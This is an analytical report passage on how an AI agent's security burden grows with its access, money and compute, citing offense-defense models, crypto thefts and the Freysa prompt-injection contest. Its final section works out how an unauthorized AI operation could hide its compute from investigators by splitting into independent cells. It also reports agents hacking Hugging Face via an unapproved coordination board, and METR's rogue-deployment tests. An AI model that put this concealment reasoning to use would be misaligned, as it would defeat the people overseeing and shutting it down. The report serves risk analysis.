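Between 2 and 5, extra effort on both sides helps the attacker, because when each side knows only a few flaws, they seldom know the same ones. Past 5, the defender has found most of the flaws, so most of the attacker's discoveries are useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

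The offense-defense balance *k* is therefore not constant. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 when the defender's is 2 (*k* is about 0.63), 2 when it is 5 (*k* is 0.4), and 5 when it is 8 (*k* is about 0.63). Once the defender's effort passes 9, the attacker can't expect to find one usable flaw, however hard it searches. In the ratio contest, by contrast, an attacker with enough resources can always improve its odds. A defender with full coverage would be safe from this one kind of attack even if an authority with an unlimited budget attempted it, but the authority could still have the defender's power cut.

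The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if discoveries overlap or if searching yields diminishing returns.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also list four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern in any kind of conflict:

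- Local defense superiority: an attack on a point achieves almost nothing if the defender has covered that point as fully as possible.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one point, and to gain something there.
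- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves about nothing if it fails at every point, and something significant if it succeeds at one.

Some kinds of access do not meet these conditions. For example, an agent with a borrowed access key has no local superiority over the issuer, who can cancel the key no matter how well the agent guards it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever saturate its defenses against missiles, because its interceptors would get in each other's way. Interceptors may also miss. If a ship fires one at every incoming missile and nine in ten hit, then one of 10 missiles gets through, and 10 of 100, so doubling both missiles and interceptors always helps the attacker. Prompt injection is probably more like missiles than software flaws, because nobody can list every misleading sentence in advance, and a filter that catches 99 percent of malicious messages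 still lets through 100 in every 10,000. An agent that takes on more inboxes can expect more malicious messages to reach it.

### When the surface keeps growing

An agent that gains access breaks the assumption that no new flaws appear, since each new system brings flaws of its own. Suppose the agent starts with 10 flaws and an effort of 5 on each side, which leaves the attacker an expected 2.5 flaws. With 20 flaws and an effort of 10 on each side, the attacker can expect 5. If the attacker's effort stays at 5, the agent must still double its own effort to keep the expected number at 2.5.

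Solving the formula for *D* gives the defensive burden directly. If *s* is the expected number of flaws that the agent will tolerate, and the attacker's effort lies between *s* and *N*, the agent needs

*D* = *N* × (1 − *s*/*A*).

| Flaws in the agent's systems | Attacker's effort | Defense needed to hold expected flaws at 2.5 | Share of flaws the agent must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
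| 20 | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 75% |

An agent's defensive burden rises in step with its attack surface, or faster if attackers also scale up. Growth therefore makes the agent safer from undiscovered flaws only when its defense grows faster than its attack surface. If defense only keeps pace, the risk stays the same at best, and it rises if attackers scale up. The burden can still fall as a share of the agent's holdings if the new systems contain a lot of value for each flaw they bring, as one large server might but fifty minor logins wouldn't.

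Because *N* counts distinct flaws, an agent's burden depends on how it grows. Twenty servers running the same software have the same flaws as one, so a defender that finds a flaw once can fix it everywhere, whereas twenty different programs have twenty sets of flaws. An agent should therefore add much less to its burden by copying what it already runs than by collecting accounts on unfamiliar systems. But if an attacker finds a shared flaw first, all twenty servers are open to attack at once. Lohn warns that such shared weaknesses could become more common if a few AI systems write most software.

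The evidence is mixed on whether real software ever runs out of flaws. *SoK* (2026), a paper on language models in vulnerability research, cites one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that repairs can also introduce flaws, as can new features, suppliers' changes and new employees.

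Faghani models this as a pool of undiscovered flaws that refills. New code and new connections add flaws, while discovery and the retirement of old systems remove them. If nothing is added, searching eventually empties the pool. If new flaws keep arriving, the long-run backlog depends on whether repairs can keep up. Better scanning finds flaws sooner but doesn't speed up repairs. For example, if an agent's new systems bring 10 flaws a week and it can repair 8, then after a year, if it has found them all, about 100 will still be waiting for repair.

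### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to search for flaws. Lohn finds the subject too varied to give a single answer about which side gains more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves the question open. One of the more predictable effects Lohn lists is that AI speeds up programming, which gives defenders more code and services to protect.

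Murphy and Stone object that the scaling argument assumes defenders invest in security, which many organizations barely do. In UK government figures they cite, 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Such organizations have gotten by partly because skilled human attackers are scarce. AI reduces the resources needed for each additional attack and shortens the time from finding a flaw to exploiting it. In the formula, *A* rises while *D* stays near zero, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. An agent working inside such a business is exposed to the same weaknesses, even if it is very good at security.

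*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker whose AI strengthens attacks whatever the defender does and also weakens the defender's AI, for instance by learning to evade a detector. The second effect is useless against a target with no AI defenses and becomes more valuable with each unit of defense the target adds, so a defender's investment can raise the attacker's return on investing. In the model, the attacker's best response rises at first but falls as defense becomes strong, and if the defender's AI is hard to weaken, the attacker gives up on AI attacks altogether.

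Bono's model also covers a defender with many systems. It compares how much one more unit of attacking AI raises the risk of a breach with how much one more unit of defending AI lowers it. Call this ratio *R*. A value below 1 favors the defender. If the defender has a fixed capacity for examining warnings and splits it evenly among *N* systems, then at the start of the arms race

*R* = *rN* / (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)),

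where *r* is the ratio for a single system and *γ* measures how far a warning on one system helps to detect attacks on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). With *r* at 0.5, chosen for illustration, the ratio comes out as follows:

| Number of systems | No sharing of warnings (*γ* = 0) | Half (*γ* = 0.5) | Full (*γ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

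Without sharing, a defender that starts with a two-to-one advantage loses it when it adds a second system. With full sharing, adding systems doesn't change the ratio, but it still raises the total risk. If each system has an independent 1 percent chance of a breach, ten systems have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one, so an agent that wants to keep its overall risk constant has to spend more as it adds systems.

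An AI agent that reads all its own logs may be able to share warnings among its accounts more easily than a company whose departments use separate tools, which would help a large agent. But some attack patterns are visible only across many organizations, and Bono notes that no single defender can produce that information. An unauthorized agent would have trouble joining a group that pools it, because membership could expose the agent.

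### Finding flaws and installing repairs

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a project that uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. Several partners found bugs more than ten times faster than before.

The strongest case that defenders can find every flaw in a system comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview, compared with 22 fixes in Firefox 148 from a collaboration with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* attributes the attackers' old advantage to bugs that skilled people could find and automated tools couldn't. An attacker could spend months looking for one such bug, while the defender had to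 worry about all of them. Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can find and the model can't, which closes the gap between people and tools. It has also seen no flaw from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doesn't expect future models to uncover entirely new kinds. Firefox is complex, but people designed it in parts that other people can reason about. Mozilla concludes that the "defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all.

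If attackers and defenders use similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis. There is a little evidence of such overlap, as the security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, code could become too complex for people to understand, and the complexity of its flaws could then grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favors defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

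Maintainers of much of the world's software can't yet patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including some that no outside firm had checked, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. That share should rise, since patches take time. But Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, observe that AI can multiply reports at machine speed while maintainers' time and money don't grow to match. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses that fix their own code move faster, and had used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of a patching tool's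 release.

A patch also protects nobody until users install it, so *D* in the formula should count installed patches. Suppose there are 10 flaws and each side finds 9. If the defender installs all 9 patches, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If it installs only 5, the attacker can expect 4.5, even though the defender found just as many flaws.

Delays in repair matter more as attackers get faster. Faghani measures exposure as the time a repair takes minus the time an attacker needs to develop a working exploit. If the repair takes 30 days and the exploit takes 20, the system is open to attack for 10 days. If AI halves the attacker's time, the system is open for 20 days, and the defender would have to finish the repair 10 days sooner to reduce that to 10 again.

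Discovery can also be the slow step. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models attackers, discovery and patching running at different speeds. In a numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defense. Patching keeps up but discovery doesn't, and the number of successful exploits goes from finite to unlimited. A defender can therefore lose ground even when every part of its defense gets faster.

An agent can repair flaws faster, and it can also separate its systems so that one break-in doesn't lead to others. Faghani simulated both remedies in a network of 260 systems where AI finds flaws eight times as fast as before. The risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with connections weakened by 60 percent, and 0.62 with both. The paper's abstract suggests that separation can beat faster repair in networks of this type, but these figures don't support that. The simulation's settings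 are assumptions rather than measurements, so the ranking might not hold elsewhere.

Often, though, an AI agent can't make the repair itself. A login to a supplier's database, for example, doesn't let it patch the database. If it had logins at ten typical British businesses, it could expect only about three to have a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and spending more on its own servers wouldn't help with the other seven. It can watch those accounts for misuse or give up the ones it rarely needs. The same risk is a reason for operators to limit an agent's permissions.

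## Money: whether larger holdings attract more attacks

Money is worth as much to a thief as to the agent that holds it, which isn't true of a supplier login. A thief can therefore compare what an attack would bring in with what it would cost. If the attack costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and yields *V*, it pays on average when

*pV* > *c*.

A larger holding justifies a costlier attack, which is the attraction effect. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 and works one time in five. It is profitable against any agent that holds more than $25,000, so an agent with $20,000 can ignore it. If that agent's balance grows to $30,000, the agent must raise the cost of the attack above $6,000 or cut its chance of success below one in six to make it unprofitable again.

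The effect has a ceiling, since a thief who wants to profit won't spend more than *V*. If the offense-defense balance stays the same, then at worst the burden against thieves grows in proportion to the money and the burden share stays constant. How close an agent comes to that ceiling depends on the kind of defense it uses.

### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm holds information whose loss would cost it *λ*. Someone attacks with probability *t*, and the attack succeeds with probability *v* if the firm buys no extra protection. The expected loss is therefore *vtλ*. Spending *z* on security lowers the attacker's chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and each dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should choose the *z* that maximizes

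[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *tλ* − *z*,

so it stops when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. For two broad classes of *S*, Gordon and Loeb find that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. It is usually much less.

A simple member of one of these classes is *S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how well security spending works. The best spending is then

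*z* = (√(*αvtλ*) − 1) / *α*.

The table applies this to an AI agent with *v* at 0.5 and *α* at 0.001, so the first $1,000 halves the attacker's chance of success. The numbers are illustrative.

| Holdings | Chance of an attack | Best spending | Share of holdings | Remaining risk of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | $1,236 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| $1 million | 10% | $6,071 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| $1 million | 100% | $21,361 | 2.1% | 2.2% |

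In the second row, the agent has ten times the money but is no more likely to face an attack. It chooses to spend about five times as much on defense, which lowers its risk. It could keep the old risk of 2.2 percent without spending more, so its defensive burden is still $1,236. In the third row, the larger balance makes an attack certain. The agent needs to spend $21,361 to bring its risk back to 2.2 percent, so ten times the money brings about 17 times the defensive burden.

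Only the first two rows follow the original model. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed because a firm usually has more influence over its own weaknesses than over the threats it faces. Their result therefore leaves out the attraction effect, so the 37 percent figure isn't evidence against it. They also assume a single threat and a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and they exclude catastrophic losses. An agent that can't continue its task once its money is gone has reason to spend more than the model's optimal amount.

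Willemson shows in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that 37 percent is not a universal limit either. He constructs cases that satisfy all the original conditions and justify spending up to 50 percent of the expected loss. If one technical condition is relaxed, the figure can come arbitrarily close to 100 percent when each additional dollar reduces the expected loss by almost the same amount. For example, if $9,900 would eliminate an expected loss of $10,000, and half that sum would eliminate only about half the loss, spending the full $9,900 makes sense. Willemson also sees no reason to think that either of the original classes describes any real system.

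### Defenses that grow with the money and defenses that don't

Some defenses work only by making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. One example is the security of a blockchain, a shared record of payments that many computers maintain without a central bank. The economist Eric Budish analyzes what this security costs in *Trust at Scale* (2025).

The network pays operators to run its computers, and more operators join until their running costs equal their earnings. Anyone who controls a majority of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same coins twice. The network is safe from a profit-seeking attacker only if assembling that majority costs more than the attack would bring in.

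Suppose an attack would take ten hours and could capture $50 million. The attack is unprofitable only if the computers cost at least $5 million an hour to run, so the network must pay their operators that much. Since nobody knows when an attack will come, the network has to pay this every hour, or about $44 billion a year. Doubling the possible gain would double that cost. These numbers are illustrative and ignore payments that the attacker itself would earn. Budish concludes that the recurring cost of security must be large relative to the one-off gain from an attack, and that it rises linearly with that gain, so it does not fall as a share of the gain as the network becomes richer.

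If an attack would destroy confidence in the currency, it might also make the attacker's own coins and equipment worthless, so a smaller payment could deter it. But the currency's security would then depend partly on the possibility of its collapse.

By contrast, guessing the private key to a wallet is equally hopeless whether the wallet contains $1,000 or $1 billion, so the burden share against this attack falls toward zero as the balance grows.

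Thieves, though, usually steal keys rather than guess them, or trick the people and machines that use them. According to Blockaid, a security company whose figures Unchained reports, attacks on keys, passwords, signing systems and other infrastructure took about $789 million in the first half of 2026. This was 74 percent of all the cryptocurrency stolen, even though flaws in code caused more of the incidents. A key doesn't need stronger mathematics to protect a larger balance, but the staff, laptops and approval procedures around it have to withstand whatever attack the balance makes worthwhile.

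### What happens to larger organizations

If larger holdings attract more attacks, larger organizations should suffer more of them. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey of businesses by the UK's technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, reports that they do. The table gives the share of each group that had an incident in the past year. Cyber crimes are the incidents that meet the legal definition of a crime.

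| Size of business | Any breach or attack | Cyber crime |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 42% | 17% |
| Small (10–49) | 46% | 24% |
| Medium (50–249) | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 48% |

Large businesses also prepare more. About 76 percent had a formal incident response plan, compared with 21 percent of micro businesses. Large businesses were still hit more often despite their stronger defenses, as the attraction effect predicts.

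Two other factors could explain the difference. The survey counts only breaches that a business noticed and was willing to report, and a company with its own security staff will notice attacks that a shop with five employees misses. Large businesses also have more people to deceive. Among businesses that suffered a cyber crime, 93 percent had experienced phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. If the 17 percent rate for micro businesses came from five employees who each had the same independent risk, a business with 250 such employees would have a risk above 99.9 percent, far more than the 48 percent that large businesses report. Headcount could therefore account for the whole difference, even if thieves don't prefer richer targets.

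Large businesses seem to lose less to ordinary breaches, relative to what they own, than small ones do. For the typical business, the most disruptive breach of the year cost nothing. The worst 5 percent of cases cost at least £4,000 for micro and small businesses and at least £10,000 for medium and large ones. But DSIT and the Home Office warn that very expensive incidents are rare and hard to capture in a survey of this size, and those are the incidents that a large balance would attract.

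Cryptocurrency allows a more direct test because anyone can look up how much money a target holds. Xiao, Killian and colleagues assembled 405 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. None of their measures of attack complexity correlated meaningfully with the amount stolen, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. Robbing a rich contract apparently didn't require a harder exploit than robbing a poor one. However, the sample leaves out every rich contract whose defenses held.

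Recent figures suggest that the amount at stake affects how attackers operate as well as how often they attack. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reports that the security firm Immunefi counted 207 incidents, the most in any six-month period, with losses of about $972 million. In decentralized finance (financial services that run on smart contracts), the median loss per exploit was 75 percent below its 2022 peak. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* attributes most of the increase in incidents to code flaws, which accounted for little of the money lost. Two thefts in April, from Drift Protocol and KelpDAO, accounted for most of the losses.

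Neither of those two thefts exploited a smart contract. According to Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year*, security standards have risen, especially at projects with a lot of money, and attackers seeking large sums have turned to long campaigns of deception against people whose machines have privileged access. A months-long campaign is worthwhile against a wallet holding $290 million but not against one holding $10,000. Rich targets also attract attacks on their code. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) quotes Blockaid's explanation that the largest code exploits concentrate on the Ethereum blockchain because the most valuable projects are there.

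### How AI changes the break-even point

Much of the cost of an attack has traditionally been skilled labor. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains how this protected small targets. Studying a program and building a working exploit takes about the same effort whether the program has ten users or ten million. Attackers therefore concentrated on rich targets and widely used software, or sent the same crude attack to everyone. An AI agent that does the work for a few dollars makes tailored attacks on obscure targets worthwhile, even if most fail.

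In the opening example, an agent with $20,000 could ignore an attack that cost $5,000 and worked one time in five. If AI reduces the cost to $50, the holdings needed for the attack to break even drop from $25,000 to $250. The agent would then have to cut the attack's chance of success below one in 400 to make it unprofitable again. An agent with $1 million was already worth attacking at $5,000, so the change matters most to agents that previously held too little to be worth attacking.

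Xiao and colleagues measured what such a search costs. On October 3, 2025, they ran two AI models in simulation against 2,849 recently launched smart contracts that had no known flaws and at least $1,000 available to trade. Each model found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Searching every contract with the cheaper model, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. On average, each flaw cost $1,738 to find and yielded $1,847, for a profit of $109.

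That profit is too small to pay for anyone's time, but the flaws were real. Four days after the models found one of them, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. The other flaw would have yielded around $2,500 at the time of the test but nearly $19,000 in June, when the contract held more money.

These figures also show whether a thief or a defender can afford to search for flaws. Suppose both use the same tool and are equally likely to find a flaw first. The thief keeps everything it can steal, while the defender is an outside researcher who earns a reward, or bug bounty, of 10 percent of the money at risk. The bounty rate and the even odds are assumptions for illustration.

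| Who is searching | Share of the money kept | Money an exploitable contract must hold to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Thief without competition | 100% | $1,738 |
| Thief racing a defender | 100% | $3,476 |
| Defender racing a thief | 10% | $34,760 |

A contract holding between about $3,500 and $35,000 is worth robbing, but the bounty is too small to justify checking it for flaws. Medium-sized holdings are therefore vulnerable if they depend on outsiders for protection.

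An owner is better placed than a bounty hunter, because it can check its own contract for $1.22 without searching thousands of others. The check costs the same whatever the balance, so it is a much smaller share of $2 million than of $2,000. The owner does need to repeat it as models improve, since thieves can repeat their searches too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* describes tools that use AI to repair smart contracts as well as tools that write exploits for them. The owner has to repair a flaw before a thief exploits it, because *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that money taken from a smart contract is often gone instantly and for good.

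The cost of attacking is still falling. Xiao and colleagues found that, across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful exploit fell by 70 percent. The same percentage cut would reduce the $1,738 in the table to about $520.

Newer models also succeed more often. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 smart contracts that attackers had exploited since January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. Among recent models, the simulated amount stolen has doubled every 0.7 months. That rate partly reflects how much money a few contracts happened to hold, since two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the value in the earlier test. Mythos Preview's success on all 12 contracts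 is better evidence of ability than that rate.

An agent might try to stay below the break-even point by splitting its money among many small wallets. This works if a thief has to pay for a new attack on each wallet, but not if the wallets all share a flaw. On one contract in the earlier benchmark, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it also drained the other pools of money with the same weakness.

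AI can also help with attacks on large holdings. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports that the groups behind the two large thefts in April appear to have used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. Cheaper attacks therefore expose small holdings without making large ones safer.

### AI agents that lost money

In two early cases, AI agents controlled funds themselves. One made a bad decision, and the other lost its money through the system that gave it instructions.

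Developers launched Freysa, an AI agent, in November 2024 as a public contest. It controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and had instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message trying to get the money. Most of each fee went into the wallet, and the fee rose with every message, from about $10 at the start to about $450 at the end. The first 481 attempts failed. The 482nd succeeded, and the agent transferred everything, about $47,000.

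The contest raised the price of an attempt to 45 times its starting level, but people kept trying because the prize grew too. By the end, an attempt was worth its price to anyone who thought it had a better than 1 percent chance of success. The agent refused 99.8 percent of the time but still lost its entire balance, because a single mistake was enough. The organizers advertised the prize and invited the attacks, so the number of attempts is a poor guide to how many an ordinary agent with $47,000 would face.

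AIXBT was an AI agent that posted about cryptocurrency markets on the social network X and had its own wallet. In March 2025 it sent a thief cryptocurrency then worth about $106,000 (55.5 ether). According to its maintainer, an intruder had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued the instructions for the transfer. The agent was built to follow instructions from the dashboard, so the thief didn't have to trick the model.

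These failures call for different defenses. AIXBT needed a more secure dashboard, while Freysa needed training to resist persuasion, because its attackers used the public interface. The cost of either defense is partly fixed, but the number and quality of attempts grow with the balance. A cap on how much the agent could send at once would have limited the loss in either case.

### A patient attacker

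The largest recent theft shows how strongly large holdings can attract attackers. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI accused North Korea. North Korea denied it.

Greig (2026) reports Binance's account of the theft in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. The breach began in June, when an engineer who wanted a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and the rest of the developer team. They then used fake job interviews, more malicious downloads and the company's own AI tools, which they had compromised. Binance also says it stopped 57 other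 attempts by North Korean hackers in 2026.

One success in 58 attempts is a success rate of about 1.7 percent. A thief who expected that rate and stood to gain $6.3 billion could spend up to about $109 million on each attempt and still break even on average. This is only a rough estimate, since the attempts surely varied in ambition, but few private companies could match that spending 58 times a year.

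A holder that faces more attempts also has to stop a larger share of them. To keep the yearly risk of a successful theft at 5 percent, a holder that faces one attempt a year can let through one in 20, while a holder that faces 58 independent attempts a year can let through fewer than one in 1,100. Even a very good security team can therefore fall short at a company this rich.

Wealth did help Binance after the theft. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company said it had replaced 98 percent of the affected token assets by October 31, about two days after the attack. Freysa had only one wallet and no reserves to refill it. An agent that keeps reserves out of a thief's reach can accept a higher risk of losing the money it has in use, so it needs less defense for that money.

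## Compute: whether a larger unauthorized operation is easier to find

An unauthorized agent can seldom outspend the authorities that want to stop it, but it can survive if they never find it. Concealment is therefore a form of defense. The burden of concealment includes whatever the agent gives up to stay unnoticed, such as renting more servers or working faster. An authorized agent avoids this burden because its operator already knows where it runs.

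Compute is harder to conceal than a password because processors take up space in a building, draw power and give off heat.

### The traces that compute leaves

Running an AI model leaves evidence in records that several parties keep for their own purposes, even if none of them is looking for AI agents. A shop sells the processors or a cloud company rents them out, a utility meters the electricity, a network provider carries the traffic, and a bank or payment service handles the bills.

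Nvidia rates its DGX H100, a server with eight processors, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts. The table compares one such server with 1,250 of them, or 10,000 processors. It assumes an illustrative rent of $2 per processor per hour and excludes power for cooling.

| | 8 processors | 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 10.2 kilowatts | about 12.8 megawatts |
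| Homes that draw the same power | 8 or 9 | about 10,600 |
| Rent per year | about $140,000 | about $175 million |

A restaurant kitchen can draw as much power as the single server, and many small companies pay cloud bills of $140,000 a year. Few buildings draw 12.8 megawatts, and a utility has to plan for a new customer of that size. A cloud company also knows the identity of any customer that spends $175 million a year.

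An unauthorized operation's size matters mainly relative to the activity around it. In a company with 100,000 processors, a job using eight of them takes up 0.008 percent of capacity and attracts little attention. A job using 10,000 would take up a tenth of capacity, and employees waiting for processors would ask who was using them.

An unauthorized operation can become easier to detect as it grows. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* describes an experiment with AI worms, programs that use a language model to break into one machine after another and copy themselves onto each. In seven days, they took over just over 60 percent of a test network of vulnerable machines. The worms used a lot of compute, and those that couldn't install a model on a new machine had to send a lot of traffic back to the old one. Defenders can notice both. A worm that spreads more slowly is less conspicuous, but it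 gives defenders more time to find it.

The agents' own work leaves traces too. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and their written reasoning. He links to an OpenAI case in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began a review three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Rein warns that such evidence is useful only if agents can't tamper with the systems that record it. An agent would probably find it harder to alter a utility's meter readings or a bank's copy of a bill than a log on its own server.

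### Whether more labor exposes or protects an operation

In 2024, AI researchers debated whether people could shut down agents that copied themselves across the internet and paid for their own compute. One side held that more labor makes such agents easier to detect and shut down. Agents that spent millions of dollars on compute would in effect be a large criminal organization, which the police would have many ways to notice. Even if people couldn't prevent the crimes that raised the money, they could fairly easily stop the agents from spending it on processors.

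The other side pictured an operation split into dozens or hundreds of cells, each of which would draw little power and have enough labor to manage its own security. Governments have found insurgencies and hacker networks very hard to eliminate, even with enormous effort. On this view, extra labor helps the agents because they can use it to run each cell independently.

Both sides could be right, because an operation could lose most of its compute and still be nearly impossible to eradicate. Those who expected cells to survive conceded that governments could limit the operation's scale and cut it off from most of the world's supply of processors. Their opponents mainly doubted that the agents could grow large enough to matter while the leading AI companies had far more compute.

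METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, studied the same threat that year in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, which is a weaker claim than predicting that they would.

### Twenty cells

Suppose an operation has 20 equal cells, and investigators have a 10 percent chance of finding each one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that they find at least one is

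1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Yet the operation loses only two cells on average, or 10 percent of its compute. The chance of losing more than half is below one in a million, and the chance of losing all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

A single site with a 10 percent chance of discovery has the same average loss, but it loses everything if investigators find it. Splitting therefore replaces a small risk of total loss with a near certainty of small losses. Whether that lowers the defensive burden depends on how much the operation has to keep. The table shows the highest chance of discovery each cell can have if the operation accepts a 5 percent risk of failure.

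| Number of cells | It must keep every cell | It must keep at least half | It must keep at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.26% | about 35% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 42% | 97% |

An operation that must keep every cell has to hide each one better as it grows, so its burden rises faster than its size, but if it needs only one cell to survive, it can hide each one less well as it grows. For example, an agent training a new AI model may need most of its processors at once, while an agent that only has to continue existing can do so on one server.

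Over several years, an operation also has to replace the cells it loses. If it loses 10 percent a year, 20 cells shrink to about seven in a decade without replacements. Maintaining 20 cells takes two new ones a year, and maintaining 200 takes 20. The number of replacements needed therefore grows in proportion to the operation's size, and the burden share stays constant, as long as a larger operation doesn't prompt a more intensive search.

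Cells also have a minimum size, because each has to hold the whole model. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. A DGX H100 server has 640 gigabytes of processor memory, so the model needs 16 servers, which draw about 160 kilowatts. An operation with 10,000 processors could have at most 78 cells. Smaller models fit on one server or even a home computer, but they are less capable, so an operation that splits into more cells has to give up some ability.

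### What the cells share

These results depend on the cells being independent, which is unlikely if copies of one agent run them all. The copies would probably use the same software, so an investigator who had learned to recognize one could search for the rest. Shared money or suppliers would also connect the cells through records that other people keep.

Suppose that each cell investigators find has some chance of leading them to all the others. With 20 cells and a 10 percent chance of finding each one directly, the results are:

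| Chance that one find exposes every cell | Investigators find at least one | Average loss | The operation loses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 10% | almost never |
| 10% | 88% | 26% | 18% |
| 50% | 88% | 66% | 64% |
| 100% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Even a weak connection greatly increases the risk to the operation, because investigators have 20 chances to exploit it. In the bottom row, the operation would be much safer at a single site with a 10 percent risk, although a site with that much compute would probably be easier to find than any one cell.

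Investigators may also find something the cells share without first finding a cell. If all the cells pay their bills from one account, and the police have a 5 percent chance of tracing and freezing it, the risk of losing everything is at least 5 percent, however many cells there are.

Cells that are truly separate each need their own income and security, and they can't share discoveries or divide up a large task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used a shared message board that nobody had approved to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, OpenAI had deployed tens of thousands of agents for a test, and about 700 took part directly in the attack. A shared board lets hundreds of agents build on each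 other's work, but anyone who finds it can read about all of them.

### METR's tests inside AI companies

The most direct evidence on how size affects concealment comes from inside the companies that build AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence to judge whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

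METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were good at engineering tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding software flaws, and much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent.

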